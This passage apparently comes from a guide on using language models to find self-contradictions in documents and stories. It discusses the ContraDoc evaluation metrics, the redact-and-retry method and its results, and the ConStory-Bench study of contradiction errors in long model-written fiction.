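Evidence recall = |E ∩ Q| ÷ |E|

Here |E ∩ Q| is the number of correct sentences quoted. In the trial paragraph, the conflicting enrolment figures are in sentences 1 and 3, so E has two members:

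| Sentences quoted | Hit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Each measure has a weakness that another makes up for. Quoting the whole document guarantees a hit but gives low precision, while quoting a single correct sentence gives perfect precision but may leave out the text it contradicts. Tan and colleagues average the scores over all contradictory documents, counting an answer of "no" as zero on each measure.

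On ContraDoc, E contains only the planted sentence, so a perfect answer that quotes both sides of the conflict has a precision of only 0.5. Precision scores on this collection therefore understate how well a model performs. A hit is also easier to get than it sounds, because the model needs to quote only one side.

### Deleting the evidence and asking again

A model that has found one contradiction may stop looking for others. Tan and colleagues try to prevent this with a method called redact-and-retry:

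1. Ask the model whether the document contradicts itself and which sentences show it.
2. If it answers "yes", delete the quoted sentences and ask the same question about what remains.
3. Repeat until it answers "no".
4. Pool all the quoted sentences.
5. Give the model the pooled list without the document, and have it choose the sentences that are truly inconsistent. It must keep at least one.

The model's first answer is the final verdict on the document. Later rounds can add evidence, but they can't correct a missed contradiction or a false alarm.

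Deleting sentences can also hide the conflict. Suppose the model wrongly quotes sentences 1 and 2 of the trial paragraph. After both are deleted, only the sentence about 380 patients remains, with nothing to conflict with. The next answer should be "no", and the pooled evidence will never include that sentence.

Tan and colleagues compared the method with three others. These are the results for GPT-4o on ContraDoc, with the number of sentences quoted for contradictory documents that the method flagged:

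| Method | Contradictory documents flagged | Sound documents flagged | Evidence hit | Evidence precision | Sentences quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 76% | 40% | 54% | 27% | 2.1 |
| Several attempts, majority verdict | 79% | 30% | 56% | 22% | 3.0 |
| Model reviews its own answer | 67% | 14% | 49% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Redact-and-retry, no filter | 76% | 40% | 63% | 20% | 6.4 |
| Redact-and-retry, with filter | 76% | 40% | 57% | 29% | 2.3 |

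With the filter, redact-and-retry gained only three points in evidence hits over a single prompt, and it needed an average of about three retries and a filter call. With the weaker model Llama 3.2, the hit rate did not improve at all. The false alarms are a more serious problem, because flagging 40 percent of sound documents would waste a lot of an editor's time however good the evidence was.

Having the model review its own answer looks more useful for deciding which documents to read. It cut the false alarm rate from 40 to 14 percent but lowered the detection rate by nine percentage points. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from about 68 to 76 percent, close to Sol's 77.7 percent on the same collection, although GPT-4o is much older. Sol might also improve if it reviewed its own answers, or doubtful labels might limit how high any model can score.

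Redact-and-retry made a larger difference when a text had two contradictions. Tan and colleagues joined pairs of contradictory ContraDoc documents to make 224 longer ones, and counted a success only if the model quoted both planted sentences. GPT-4o never quoted both with one prompt. It quoted about two sentences on average, which suggests that it usually reported only one conflict. Redact-and-retry without the filter found both planted sentences in 35 percent of the documents, but adding the filter cut this to 5 percent.

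The joined documents are artificial because their halves cover unrelated subjects, but an editor still should not treat a model's first list of contradictions as complete. For an important report, it makes sense to keep the unfiltered list, since eight sentences are quick to check. It would also be sensible to ask the model again after correcting each conflict, which avoids deleting only half of one.

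### Contradictions in long stories

ContraDoc's contradictions were inserted deliberately, and its documents are short. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies the errors that models make on their own. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a basic plot, while others give an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

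The checker, which runs on o4-mini, combines whole-text reading with comparison in pairs:

1. Read the story with five separate prompts, on timeline, characters, setting, factual details and style, and extract suspicious passages.
2. Compare the extracted passages in pairs and label each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, record the two quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reasoning.
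4. Put the results in a standard report.

The first step works as a filter, and the quotations let a reader confirm or reject each finding.

To test the checker, the researchers had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 55 percent of them, and 88 percent of its alarms were correct. It found about 60 percent of the errors in the timeline, characters and factual details, but only 35 percent of those in style. Two professional writers of web novels found far fewer errors, on average about 14 percent according to the results table and 17 percent according to the text. They each checked 200 stories in two days at a dollar a story, so their results are a poor guide to what careful readers could achieve.

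These are some of the error rates on the benchmark itself, averaged over each model's stories:

| Model | Average length in words | Errors flagged per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 |

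Newer models have since replaced all of these. The checker flagged an error in at most about one in eleven of GPT-5's stories, which is impressive at that length. The error rates have to account for length because the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length, and GPT-4o wrote only about an eighth of what the prompts requested.

The true rates could be higher or lower. The checker missed nearly half of the planted errors, so it probably misses many natural ones. Its precision may also be worse than 88 percent on stories with few errors. The test stories averaged five planted errors, while GPT-5's stories averaged 0.09 flagged errors, so a few false alarms could account for much of GPT-5's total. The differences between the best models are therefore less certain than the gap between GPT-5 and MiniMax-M1.

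The most common errors were in factual details, such as changes in a character's appearance, name or age, and in the timeline, such as clashing dates and durations. Some of the 19 subtypes, such as abandoned plot threads and shifts in style, are not self-contradictions because they don't involve conflicting statements.

The contradictions tended to come well after the facts they conflicted with. For errors in dates and geography, the gap between the two passages was about 30 percent of the story's length, or some 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. For shifts in narrative perspective, it was only about 5 percent. An editor who checks each chapter separately would catch many of the perspective errors but miss many of the others.

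Li, Guo and colleagues report that contradictory passages cluster between 40 and 60 percent of the way through a story. Their average positions for seven common error types are mostly a little earlier, between 34 and 49 percent, with perspective errors at 12 percent. If two conflicting passages fell at random places in a story, the later one would be about 67 percent of the way through on average. The errors therefore seem to come earlier than chance would suggest, but the checker may be better at finding errors in that part of the story.

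The text was also less predictable to the model at these points. In two Qwen models, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities was 12 and 19 percent higher in the erroneous passages than in the stories as a whole. This agrees with evidence that models often make errors when they are uncertain, but the difference is too small to identify a contradiction by itself.

### Contradictions that belong in the text

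Writers sometimes contradict themselves on purpose. An unreliable narrator may claim to have been at home all evening and later describe the street outside the victim's house. Both statements belong in the story, and changing one to match the other would damage it. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their checker cannot distinguish deliberate contradictions or surprise endings from mistakes.

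The benchmark's own examples show how easily a checker can misread a story. In one, a very shy student stands up and boasts to the whole class. The benchmark labels this as inconsistent characterization, but the story also says her classmates were astonished, so the change may be the point of the scene. Another example is labeled as a timeline error but doesn't appear to contain one. John goes to the cinema "yesterday", and the next morning he tells colleagues about last night's film.

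Reports have their own legitimate contradictions, such as when the writer presents an argument and later rejects it. The prompt should therefore instruct the judge to check who makes each statement, what date it applies to, and whether any passage explains the difference. That explanation may be pages away from both statements, so the judge needs the whole text for this task.
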